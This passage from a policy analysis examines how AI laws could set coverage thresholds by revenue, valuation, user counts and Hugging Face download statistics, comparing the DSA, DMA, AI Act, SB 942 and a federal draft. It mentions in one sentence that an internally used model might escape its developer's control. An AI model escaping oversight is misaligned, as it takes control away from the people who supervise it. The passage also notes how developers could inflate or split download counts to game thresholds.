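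*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists what companies charged on September 24, 2026 for output, the text a model writes. Prices ranged from $1.50 per million tokens for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to $12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Companies usually charge less for input, the text a model reads, and even less for input they have recently processed.

The mix of token types can matter more than the list price. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. But in *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of AI agents that use computers, the model processed 663 million tokens at an estimated cost of $3,003, an average of $4.53 per million. The table applies several of these prices to the same 10 trillion tokens a month.

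| Price used | Per million tokens | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Example above | $0.50 | $60 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, output | $1.50 | $180 million |
| Grok 4.3, output | $2.50 | $300 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, average in *CLASHarness* | $4.53 | $544 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, output | $12.00 | $1.44 billion |

The same free model would be below the $500 million threshold at the first three prices and above it at the last two. Using the price of a paid model of equal ability could still change the answer tenfold, because *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* finds that open models are 90 percent cheaper than closed ones of the same intelligence. Models also need different numbers of tokens for the same work. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), two models wrote computer-checkable proofs of the same material, which cost $4.24 with an open-weight DeepSeek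 model and an estimated $26.68 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

For an open-weight model, the most defensible price to use is what independent hosts charge to run that exact model. It is a real price for the same product, and competition among hosts keeps it close to the cost of running the model. But someone who downloads the weights already pays for the chips and electricity that this price covers. An estimate based on it therefore measures how much people use the model, not how much money the developer gave up.

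Many free users would also use less, or nothing, if they had to pay. Only about a quarter of the people surveyed by Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a paid subscription. Usage seems less sensitive to price in *State of AI* (2026), which finds that a 10 percent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage on OpenRouter. But this compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, which hides some of the effect of price. It also compares one price with another, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a free product started to cost money.

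Still, revenue understates how much open models are used, and counting usage corrects for this. On OpenRouter in 2025, closed models had about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue, according to a study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that ITPro covered. Closed models therefore earned about six times more per token than open models. If that ratio still held in June 2026, open models would have earned only about 27 percent of revenue, despite having 69 percent of usage.

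### What a coverage test can borrow

Market share is a poor basis for deciding which developers a law covers. Someone has to define the market before calculating a share, and in the Meta case that took almost five years. A developer that needs to know in advance whether a law covers it cannot wait that long. A share also falls when rivals grow. A free model with 100 million users has half of a market of 200 million people and a tenth of a market of a billion, though the same number of people depend on it in both cases. Drafters can use competition authorities' measures, such as active users, but set the threshold as a fixed number instead of a percentage.

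Market power is also a poor measure of danger. The laboratory that spends $1.2 billion on a frontier model and publishes the weights has no market share on release day, while a company that dominates the market for free grammar checkers may have a model that could not hurt anyone. Dominance matters more if the law is concerned with dependence, because a service's failure harms people more when they have no alternative. In that case, the evidence from outages on whether users switch to other services may be more useful than market share.

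Putting a money value on free use is of limited help in deciding which developers a law covers. Surveys of how much money people would accept to give up a model are too imprecise to decide whether a particular developer has legal duties. Multiplying usage by a price gives a more precise figure, but the regulator must already know how many tokens people processed, so it could set the threshold in tokens and avoid arguments about the price. The one advantage of a dollar figure is that the law could add free use to revenue and keep a single threshold. The law would then need an official price, updated regularly. As AI gets cheaper and that price falls, a developer could drop below the threshold even while people used its model more.

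The value investors put on a company is a more promising way to find large developers without revenue. Tencent's second investment in DeepSeek, reportedly about 10 billion yuan for less than 2 percent of the company, implies a value of more than 500 billion yuan (about $74 billion). That is over 10,000 times DeepSeek's estimated 2025 revenue. A law could cover any developer whose shares sold in the past two years at a price implying a value above, say, $5 billion. License deals could also count, as they did for Inflection. Poolside would then count as a significant developer because of its $6 billion license to Nvidia, even if it never sells access to a model.

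Valuations also have gaps. They rise and fall with the stock market, and investors sometimes accept a high price in return for special rights, such as getting their money back first if the company fails. A start-up could also borrow money on terms that postpone setting its value. A laboratory inside a large company has no share price, although its parent's revenue is usually enough to bring it under the law. A nonprofit such as the Allen Institute for AI has no shares to sell, so it has no valuation.

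## Counting users

A count of users works even for a developer with no revenue or a nonprofit with no share price. It also measures how many people depend on a model, which lawmakers may care about directly. Several laws and bills already count users, but they differ on who is a user and over what period to count.

### Five user thresholds

| Law or bill | Threshold | Period | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
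| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Average over six months | Risk assessments, audits and other duties for very large platforms and search engines |
| EU Digital Markets Act (DMA) | 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | Each of the last three financial years | Presumption that the company is a "gatekeeper" with extra duties toward rivals and customers |
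| EU AI Act | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | None given | Presumption that a model has a high impact on the EU market |
| California's SB 942 | More than 1 million monthly visitors or users | None given | Duty to mark AI-generated images, video and audio |
| Ball's 2025 federal draft | 25 million monthly users in the United States | Average over twelve months | Duty to publish how the developer intends its model to behave |

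The DSA threshold equals 10 percent of the EU's population. Services that reach that many people may pose disproportionate risks compared with smaller ones, according to the recitals of the final text (Council of the EU, 2022). Ball's threshold is about 7 percent of the US population.

To be covered by the DMA, a company must have enough users, offer the service in at least three EU countries, and have either annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. A company with little revenue can therefore meet the financial test through its valuation.

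The AI Act's figure of 10,000 registered business users has a weaker effect, because it is one of several criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk. A developer whose model reaches that figure has no extra duties until the Commission designates the model. The number of registered end users is another criterion, but it has no threshold.

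SB 942 has by far the lowest threshold for individual users, at one million, which makes sense because its main duty is narrow. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes that duty as one to "watermark" AI-generated content. The system must be publicly accessible in California, but its users don't have to live there.

Ball would apply the 25 million threshold only to developers whose products minors may foreseeably use. Developers of language models designed primarily for children would have the same duty no matter how few users they had.

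### Who counts as a user

Under the DSA, a person counts as a user of a platform if they see or hear what is on it, even if they never click, buy or register. The EU's General Court has confirmed that a platform can't leave out people who refused cookies or never made a purchase, as Garot explains in *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)*. A platform can leave out accidental visits, and the minimum length of a visit can be from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. Businesses that advertise on a platform also count, according to Matheson's *European Commission publishes guidance on DSA requirement to publish user numbers*.

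The definition of a user is narrower for search engines. A user must submit a query and see results, as Wilson Sonsini's *DSA* (2023) notes. The owners of the websites in those results don't count as users.

Ball would count people in the United States who start at least one "authenticated session or API call" in a month. "Authenticated" normally means the person has logged in. If a free chatbot works without an account, its logged-out visitors count under the DSA but not under Ball's definition. A developer could therefore lower its count under Ball's draft, without losing users, by dropping its login requirement.

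The next step is to remove duplicates. Under the DSA, someone who uses the same service on a phone and a laptop should count once, where possible. This is easy if the person logs in on both devices. Without a login, the developer sees two visitors. According to Allen & Overy's *The European Commission publishes guidance on DSA*, the duty to count users neither requires nor permits the developer to track people to match them. The developer can instead survey a sample of users to estimate how many devices each person has. Under the DMA, companies report their logged-in totals and, if they have the data, a separate figure that includes logged-out users, based on identifiers such as IP addresses or cookies.

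The DSA lets providers subtract bots and scrapers from their user counts if they can do so without collecting more personal data. They don't have to, so two similar companies can report different totals. Ball's definition covers only natural persons, which excludes bots.

When a company has several products, the DSA counts each service's users separately, while Ball would add up the users of "substantially similar offerings", including those of affiliates. Suppose a company has three chatbots with 20 million users each. None reaches the DSA threshold of 45 million. If all the users are American, Ball's total could be as high as 60 million, though it would be lower if some people use more than one of the chatbots, because each person is counted once. The draft doesn't define "substantially similar", but it would let the Federal Trade Commission set the counting method.

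Finally, the developer averages the monthly figures, which keeps one unusual month from deciding the result but delays coverage of fast-growing products. The DSA partly makes up for this delay by letting regulators ask fast-growing services for more frequent counts. According to its recitals, a high turnover or market value may indicate that a service will grow quickly.

### One chatbot with three totals

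Suppose all of a chatbot's users live in one territory where three of these definitions apply. In December the developer records 38 million accounts and 52 million logged-out browsers. It finds that 1 million accounts are bots and 2 million are second accounts, which leaves 35 million people who logged in. Bots make up 8 million of the browsers, and the developer estimates from a survey that another 19 million belong to people it has already counted. The remaining 25 million bring the total to 60 million people, of whom 50 million saw web search results in at least one answer.

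SB 942 has no rule on duplicates or bots, so the developer might add the accounts and browsers and get 90 million. Under the DSA, the developer would count the 50 million people who saw search results. If that number had grown by 3 million a month from 35 million in July, the six-month average would be 42.5 million. Under Ball's draft, the developer would count the 35 million people who logged in. If that number had grown by 2 million a month from 13 million in January, the twelve-month average would be 24 million.

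| Definition | December | Average | Threshold | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 942 | 90 million | Not required | 1 million | Yes |
| DSA, as a search engine | 50 million | 42.5 million | 45 million | Not yet |
| Ball's draft | 35 million | 24 million | 25 million | Not yet |

The chatbot's December figure exceeds the threshold in every row, but two of the thresholds apply to averages, and its averages are still below them. If growth continued, both averages would cross their thresholds in January, at 45.5 million and 26 million. Ball would then give the developer 120 days from the end of January to publish its document.

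How the developer treats duplicates could also change the result. If it had no survey and left the 19 million duplicate browsers in, its DSA average would probably be well above 45 million.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

ChatGPT searches the web for some answers, and OpenAI publishes a user count only for this search feature. The table shows the feature's average monthly users in the EU.

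| Figure for | Users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Published April 2026 | About 159 million |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the third comes from *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026). The fourth comes from *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026), and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

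ChatGPT search passed the threshold in the period that ended in September 2025, but the Commission did not designate it until August 31, 2026. In April 2026, the Commission was still assessing whether the DSA's strictest rules could apply to ChatGPT at all, though the number of users was not in dispute. It concluded that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer queries by searching the web, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, more than a year after the period in which ChatGPT search passed the threshold. A law written for AI could avoid much of this delay by defining which services it covers.

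The published count leaves out people who used ChatGPT without triggering a search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) calls the search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU, but they may be a large share. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 percent of prompts. If every prompt had that chance of triggering a search, 95 percent of people who sent five prompts in a month would see search results at least once. The true share is probably lower, because some people use ChatGPT only for tasks that rarely need a search, such as editing text.

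Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone who uses ChatGPT, because every user has access to the search feature and ChatGPT determines automatically when to use it. They also argue that a model answering without searching does much the same job as a search engine, since it was trained on much of the internet. This second argument fits the DSA's text less well, because the DSA defines a search engine's users as people who see information "indexed and presented" on its interface. A model's weights are not an index in the ordinary sense, and the model usually can't show which website an answer came from.

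ChatGPT's users could also be counted separately for its role as an online platform. Paying users can build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and share them with the public, much as people post videos on a video site. Lorente and Gardhouse think GPTs make ChatGPT partly a platform, but the number of people who use them is unknown.

Which users are counted may affect whether the law covers OpenAI more than what OpenAI must do once covered. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. OpenAI must also assess risks from the search service's "related systems", which may include the ordinary chat function.

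They also think designation under the DMA, which covers search engines too, is now plausible. It could take time, though. According to OpenAI's published figures, ChatGPT search was well below 45 million users in 2024, so it could not meet the DMA's three-year test before the end of 2027. The Commission can designate a company that misses the numerical tests, but only after a market investigation.

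### Disputed counts in court

The online fashion shop Zalando sells its own products alongside those of other sellers. Only the other sellers' listings make it an online platform under the DSA. More than 83 million people a month used the site, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count, based on the other sellers' share of its sales. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in September 2025, according to the CJEU's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025). The same product page could contain offers from both Zalando and other sellers, so Zalando couldn't tell who had seen the other sellers' information, and the Commission was entitled to count all of the site's users.

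A chatbot provider could have the same problem. If its records don't show which users saw search results, a regulator could count all of its users. OpenAI avoids this by counting its search users separately. The Zalando approach would also work well in an AI law, because it gives developers a reason to keep good records.

Zalando also objected that the definition of a user was so vague that companies would count differently. The court accepted that some might overestimate, but Garot explains that it did not see this as a problem because deciding whether a company has exceeded a threshold doesn't require an exact total, while an underestimate could let a large platform escape its duties. This reasoning works for a company with 83 million users, but not for one with 43 million that reports 46 million. Zalando has appealed.

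Amazon's count was easier to settle because the company had published a figure above 45 million users, according to the EU General Court's judgment in *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025). Amazon still challenged its designation, but lost.

The exact number of users matters more for the fees that very large services pay toward their supervision, since each company's share depends on it. This supervision cost €42.56 million in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) describes how the Commission calculated the fees for 2023 using estimates from two data companies, SensorTower and Similarweb. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and the court annulled the fee decisions in September 2025. It held that the Commission should have set its counting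 method in a general rule instead of in decisions about individual companies, and that the same method must apply to both fees and designations. The Commission has appealed.

Observers disagree about whether the court approved the use of outside estimates. Garot thinks it did, while *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (Tar and Newman, 2025) concludes that the court left open whether relying on them is fair. For AI, such estimates could help check how many people visit a chatbot's website or use its app, but they would miss most people who reach the model through another company's product.

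Business users have proved harder to count than individuals. On June 3, 2026, the General Court upheld the designation of Meta's Messenger under the DMA but annulled the designation of Marketplace, Meta's classified ads service. Harneys' *EU Court partially annuls Meta's "gatekeeper" designations under the Digital Markets Act* (2026) calls the ruling the first successful challenge to a DMA designation. *General Court partially annuls Meta's designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that Messenger has its own app, which people can use without an active Facebook account, and that the court accepted the Commission's method of counting its users.

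In July 2023, shortly before the Commission designated Marketplace, Meta limited how many advertisements each user could post, which removed the criterion for telling businesses from private sellers, according to Agence Europe's *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace*. The court ruled that the Commission should not have relied only on data from the previous three years. An AI developer could cause a similar problem by merging its business and personal accounts. A drafter could reduce this risk by requiring developers to ask customers whether they are using the product for work.

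A count can also fall, but under the DSA a service loses its designation only after a full year below the threshold. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a pornography site, in May 2025. The site's operator then asked the court to annul the original 2023 designation as well, arguing that new data showed the site had never had enough users (Brandstätter, 2025, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*).

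### Business customers with millions of users

Suppose ten companies build the same model into apps that have 10 million users each. Under the AI Act's criterion, the model has only ten business users, even though up to 100 million people may depend on it. If 10,000 hairdressers each open a business account to write the occasional advertisement, the Act presumes under the same criterion that the model they use has a high impact on the EU market.

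Ball's definition gives an uncertain answer for the ten apps. An app normally sends all its requests through one API account owned by the app's company. Each person who types a question arguably "initiated" the API call, but the model's developer can't identify these people and would probably count only the engineers who set up the accounts, if it counted anyone.

A law could require large business customers to tell the developer how many users they have. Adding these numbers together would count some people more than once, because some people use several apps. If ten apps have 10 million users each, the total is between 10 million, if the same people use all ten, and 100 million, if nobody uses more than one. A survey could narrow that range, but it would be unnecessary if the lower figure already exceeded the law's threshold.

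The DMA avoids some of these difficulties by defining a business user differently for each type of service. For a search engine, every business with a website in the index counts. A chatbot that searches the whole web would easily have 10,000 business users under that definition, even if none of them had opened an account. The definition suits a law about how large platforms treat the businesses that depend on them, but it doesn't measure how many businesses use a model.

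### AI agents as users

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, now use online services. Suppose a chatbot's search feature has 50 million monthly visitors, 6 million of which are agents. The DSA allows but does not require providers to subtract bots, so the provider could report 44 million and stay below the threshold, or report 50 million and reach it.

Subtracting AI agents from a user count can make it too low. If someone asks an agent to find a flight and the agent uses a site's search feature, that person relies on the results without visiting the site, so subtracting the agent removes a real user. But if one person runs 20 agents, counting each agent adds 19 users who do not exist. The best approach is to count the people the agents work for, which is possible if the agents log in through those people's accounts.

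Ball's definition would probably do this for an individual who starts an agent from a personal account. It works less well for companies. A bank might run 10,000 agents day and night through a single API account and add at most a few people to the developer's user count. The number of tokens processed would better measure how much the bank depends on the model.

### Models used only inside the company

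A developer can also keep its most powerful model for its own staff. Such a model might help design weapons or escape its developer's control even with no outside users. If the law counted 3,000 employees who used it all day, the total would still be far below every threshold for individual users in the table.

Ball deals with this through a spending test. A developer would have to publish a safety framework if it and its affiliates had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the preceding 36 months. The framework would have to explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks from internal use. The laboratory that spends $1.2 billion on a frontier model would therefore need a framework even if it never released the model, provided that at least $1 billion counted as research and development in that period. The user threshold applies only to the separate document on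 how the developer intends its model to behave, which matters mainly to people who use the model.

### People who run downloaded weights

Ball's definition counts only sessions and API calls with "the developer's AI system", which is its biggest flaw for developers that give their weights away. The draft defines an AI system as one or more models together with the code, settings, interfaces and infrastructure that make them work. Someone who runs downloaded weights on a laptop has put together a separate system, so that person isn't counted as one of the developer's users. Neither are people who use the model through an unrelated hosting company.

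Suppose a developer has 5 million American users on its own website, while other companies serve the same model to 60 million. Its user count under Ball's definition is 5 million, a fifth of the threshold. If it closed the website and sent its users to the other hosts, its count would be zero. A company that earns money from its website would be reluctant to close it, but one that offers the chatbot free and without advertisements would save the cost of running it.

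One of the other companies might have to publish the document instead. Under the draft, anyone who fine-tunes a model, or trains it further for a particular purpose, is the developer of the new version. A company that fine-tuned an open model for an app with 30 million American users would therefore be covered if minors might use the app. A company that ran the original weights unchanged in an app of the same size would not be covered, because it did not develop anything, and so nobody would have to publish how the model should behave.

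The draft recognizes open-weight release as a way of distributing a model, but only as something courts should consider when someone sues over harm. The Federal Trade Commission's power to set counting methods might not fix the gap, because the definition itself excludes these users.

The AI Act's criterion has a similar weakness because it depends on the number of registered business users, and a developer that lets anyone download its weights without registering may have none. If the developer required registration, it could lose any open-source exemption it has. The Commission can still designate the model on other grounds, such as its capabilities.

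The DSA applies to whoever runs a service. If a company builds a search chatbot on somebody else's open model, that company counts the users, and the publisher of the weights has none to count. This is reasonable for risks the company controls, such as which websites the chatbot cites, but less so for a dangerous ability in the weights, which every copy has.

SB 942 has the broadest wording. It covers anyone who produces a generative AI system with more than a million monthly visitors or users, wherever the system runs. On a literal reading, people who use downloaded copies count toward the million, although the developer may be unable to tell when the total passes it.

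## Counting downloads and third-party use

After a developer publishes a model's weights, the easiest number to find about their use elsewhere is the number of downloads. Hugging Face, a company whose website is the main library of open-weight models, shows the past month's downloads on each model's page. Lawmakers do not seem to have used this number as a threshold. The EU's AI Act and DSA, SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, the FRONTIER Act and Ball's draft use compute, revenue, spending or users instead. A download count is public and costs a regulator nothing, but it is only loosely related to how many people use a model.

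### What happens to a model after release

A popular model soon exists in many versions. Volunteers and companies compress it through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. They also convert it to the file formats that particular programs need, or fine-tune it for a language or a task. Cloud companies sell access to copies on their own servers, and other organizations run private copies.

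The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on hundreds of tasks in mathematics, software and hacking. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran a compressed version on its own cloud servers, and sent no requests to Z.ai. All of this testing may have added only a few downloads to the public count.

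Many people download repackaged copies of a model rather than the original files. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for more than 22 percent of downloads of recent models. Those downloads appear on the repackager's page, not the original developer's.

### What Hugging Face's counter records

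Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for certain "query files", by default a small settings file, according to its *Models Download Stats*. Counting every file would exaggerate the total, because a large model can consist of dozens of files. Every request counts, even if the software only asks for information about the query file without fetching it, so a program that checks whether its copy is up to date can add a download without receiving any weights.

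Hugging Face tells publishers that their model download figures are "not deduplicated by user", so repeated requests from the same person count separately. It offers counts of unique downloaders only as a paid add-on. For datasets, however, everything that one internet address downloads within five minutes counts as one download, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*.

Each file downloaded in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, counts as a separate download. Someone who downloads everything on a page with 12 compressed versions of a model adds 12 downloads, though most people take only one file.

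The counter can also miss downloads. In the Hugging Face forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a user complains that the counter did not record real downloads of a model but did record requests for an unrelated dummy settings file. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, another user found that the all-time totals of several models had fallen from one day to the next, which should never happen with a cumulative count.

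One user can produce thousands of downloads. If a software company tests its product 200 times a day and each test requests a model's settings file, the tests add 6,000 downloads in a 30-day month, even if nobody uses the model. Longpre and colleagues report that the automated tests of vLLM, a program for running language models, repeatedly download OPT-125M, an old model that few people use. Conversely, if a company downloads a model once, stores it, and builds an app for 10 million people, the counter may record only one download.

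### What the measurements show

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models, using Hugging Face's own records and daily snapshots of its public totals. It counts every download request, after removing some unexplained spikes from the older data. Longpre and colleagues use Hugging Face's internal logs on 851,000 models of all kinds, including image generators. They count at most one download per user per day. Their main comparisons include only downloads of models less than a year old, because older models attract so much automated traffic.

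The table compares Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama on these and two other measures.

| Measure | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total downloads, counting every request | 942.1 million by March 2026 | 128.2 million by January 2026 | 476.0 million by March 2026 |
| Share of downloads, once per user per day, for models created August 2024 to August 2025 | 4.6% | 9.6% | Outside the top ten |
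| Share of new derivative models, February 2026 | 69% | Not given | 11% |
| Share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter, January 2026 | Not given | 31.1% | 0% |

Qwen is far ahead of DeepSeek if every request counts as a download. Its models had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026 alone, more than DeepSeek's total up to January. In the data of Longpre and colleagues, however, DeepSeek has twice Qwen's share. Their data end earlier and cover more kinds of model, but the counting rule probably explains part of the difference. Qwen includes many small models, which programmers often load in automated tests, while DeepSeek is known for very large ones. According to Lambert and Brand, a model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion.

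The two studies also differ on where downloaded models come from. Lambert and Brand attribute 56 percent of downloads to Chinese developers, 35 percent to American ones and 8 percent to European ones. Longpre and colleagues attribute 17.1 percent to China and 15.8 percent to the United States, because they credit whoever uploaded the files. Individuals with no listed organization account for 33.8 percent, and international or online groups for 23.8 percent. Many of these uploads are repackaged or adapted versions of models from large companies.

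A derivative is a version of a model that somebody has fine-tuned or otherwise adapted. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops* that Qwen has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand find derivatives through a label in which the uploader names the parent model. They leave out simple format conversions and anything with five downloads or fewer, but they still attribute an odd jump in June 2024 to spam. The number of derivatives is a good sign of what programmers like to build on, but it is a poor measure of how many people rely on a model, because one derivative may have six downloads while another runs an app with millions of users.

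Token counts measure actual use more closely than download counts do. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data on its ten most-used open models for each month. Chinese models processed 72.7 percent of the top ten's tokens in January 2026. Llama's recorded share of zero probably means that none of its models made the top ten, not that nobody used them. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, reached 27.2 percent of the tokens in January without a matching rise in downloads. A few hosts can serve a huge number of requests from a few copies, so a download threshold could miss a model like this.

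Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it because they thought its customer base and selection of models were too limited, and its figures were skewed toward models that have no API elsewhere.

CAISI has used both downloads and OpenRouter data. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January, to about 11 times the earlier number. The starting point was low because DeepSeek released R1, its first widely known model, that same January. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about 25 percent more than the American open-weight model CAISI used for comparison.

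CAISI compared downloads of Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, with those of two other models one month after each model's release. Kimi had 10 percent as many as DeepSeek R1 and less than 5 percent as many as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. This comparison is fairer than one based on growth since January, because each model had been available for the same length of time. But CAISI doesn't publish such figures regularly. Its 2026 evaluations of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro contain none, and neither does the UK AISI / CAISI assessment of Kimi K3.

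A model can be downloaded often but rarely used in research papers. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, of the papers that used a single model family, 22.0 percent used Qwen and 0.7 percent used gpt-oss. Yet the smaller gpt-oss model alone had 68.3 million downloads by May 2026. Timing explains part of the gap, since gpt-oss came out only in August 2025 and papers take months to write.

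### What each source misses

| Source | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads | Requests for certain files | Other download sites, use of stored copies, people who use the model through a host |
| Derivative counts | Adapted versions on Hugging Face | Private versions, versions whose uploader doesn't name the parent |
| OpenRouter tokens | Text that passes through OpenRouter | Requests sent directly to a developer or cloud company, private servers, personal computers |
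| Research papers | Models that researchers name | Almost all use outside research |

The biggest gap in Hugging Face's data may be in China, where developers also publish on the site ModelScope, so a model could be very popular there and have only modest download counts on Hugging Face. Use of private copies goes uncounted in every country. For example, a bank that runs a model for 50,000 employees on its own servers appears in none of these sources after the first download. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* concludes that no central source can show how far open models have spread, because anyone with enough hardware can run them.

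Lambert and Brand argue that the gaps matter little for broad trends, since the available measures of use strongly correlate with downloads. That is reasonable for a study of the whole market, but it does not help much with a coverage test, which has to classify each developer correctly, including exceptions like Xiaomi.

### From downloads to users

The smaller gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-20b, can run on a good laptop. The table gives a low and a high estimate of the model's monthly users, based on its 68.3 million downloads and two sets of assumptions. The assumptions are illustrative because nobody has measured these numbers for gpt-oss.

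| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Start with recorded downloads | 68.3 million | 68.3 million |
| Remove automated tests and bots | 5% remain: 3.4 million | 50% remain: 34.2 million |
| Divide by downloads per person | 20 each: 171,000 people | 2 each: 17.1 million people |
| Keep those who still use it in a given month | 30%: 51,000 | 60%: 10.2 million |
| Add people who got a copy elsewhere | None: 51,000 | As many again: 20.5 million |
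| Add people who use it through other companies' apps | None: 51,000 | 20 million more: 40.5 million |

The high estimate is almost 800 times the low one. Even if every user were American, a regulator could not tell from the download count whether the model had passed the 25-million-user threshold in Ball's draft.

Both estimates are extreme, because every assumption in each column pushes the answer the same way. If the five uncertainties are independent, some will probably cancel out. The usual way to combine independent errors that multiply is to add the squares of their logarithms and take the square root. This gives a range of about 250,000 to 8 million users, so the high end is still 32 times the low end. That range would put the model below Ball's threshold, but a single app with 30 million American users could push it over without visibly changing the download count.

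The first two adjustments, for automated traffic and repeated downloads, account for a 100-fold difference between the low and high estimates. Hugging Face could narrow the range for both, since it already sells publishers counts of unique downloaders. Those counts would still include some bots, and they wouldn't help with the last row of the table, which only the companies that run the apps can fill in.

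### How to raise or lower the count

Raising a download count is easy. A script that requests a model's settings file once a second could add 31.5 million downloads in a year, more than the 24.8 million that DeepSeek-R1 had by May 2026. Hugging Face may block such obvious traffic, but its explanation of the counter mentions no filter. Software Mansion's *Function* documents a command meant to increase the Hugging Face counter when a program fetches a file from the company's own pages. The command may only ensure that real downloads are counted, but the same method would raise the count even if nobody downloaded the model.

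Developers usually want a higher download count because it makes them look popular. If a law covered only developers above a download threshold, they would have a reason to want a lower one. For the price of renting a few servers, a company could also try to inflate a small rival's count and push it over the threshold, where it would face expensive duties.

A developer could lower its count by spreading a model over several pages. DeepSeek-V3 and two of its successors have separate pages on Hugging Face, for the ordinary reason that they are different versions. By May 2026, they had 16.5 million, 5.2 million and 16 million downloads. A threshold of 20 million downloads per page would miss all three, but the same threshold applied to their total of 37.7 million would cover them. A drafter should therefore add up downloads of all versions from a developer and its affiliates, even though this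 counts people who tried several versions more than once.

A developer that moved its models to another site would be harder to deal with. If it published only on its own website, other people would soon upload copies to Hugging Face under their own names. Longpre and colleagues, in some analyses, credit downloads of an adapted model to the developer of the original. A law could do the same, but it would rely on uploaders to name the parent model honestly, or on officials to identify it. Deleting a page can also hide past downloads. Longpre and colleagues collected data only on models that were still public at the time, so a regulator would need the hosting site to keep records of deleted pages.

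### Who should report the numbers

The developer knows the least about third-party use. It can list the pages where it has published its models and any companies that pay it for a license, but it can't count people who run the weights elsewhere. It could learn more by requiring users to register, but it might then lose the EU's open-source exemption.

A model library such as Hugging Face could report the number of unique downloaders at little extra cost, and could probably estimate their countries from their internet addresses. It would not need to report on every publisher, because the 50 most downloaded account for about 80 percent of all downloads from Hugging Face, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*. However, a library can record only who downloads a model, not who uses it.

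*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) would put the duty on whoever runs a model for other people. The European Commission's research center published the study, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position. The study rejects Hugging Face downloads as a measure of reach because download counts don't show how many people use a model in a given month, when that number falls again, or how many users are in the EU. Closed models also have no download counts.

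Under the proposal, hosts with enough users would report every month how many people had used each model through an app or website, and how many accounts had used it through an API. A person or account would count only after sending the model more than one request. The regulator would add up the reports for each model. The proposal puts the likely cutoff for reporting in the thousands of users, which would bring in hundreds of hosts, and suggests that a model's reach should matter for its classification only when it has millions of users.

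This would fix much of the problem with Ball's definition. The developer with 5 million users on its own website and 60 million on other companies' services would have a count of up to 65 million instead of 5 million, because those companies would report their users too.

Röttger and colleagues consider the effect of double counting negligible. This seems optimistic, since many people may use the same model through several services. They also leave out people who run a model only for themselves, doubting that there are enough of them to matter. That is probably right for very large models, which need expensive hardware, but less certain for models that run on a laptop or phone.

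Hosts would also need a rule for modified models. If 1,000 companies each fine-tune the same model slightly and report users under 1,000 different names, each version might have too few users to reach the threshold. Hosts could borrow the EU's cutoff for modified models, one-third of the original training compute, and count users of any smaller modification toward the original model. This would work as long as hosts know which model they are running and have to name it in their reports.

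## Measuring training compute and development spending

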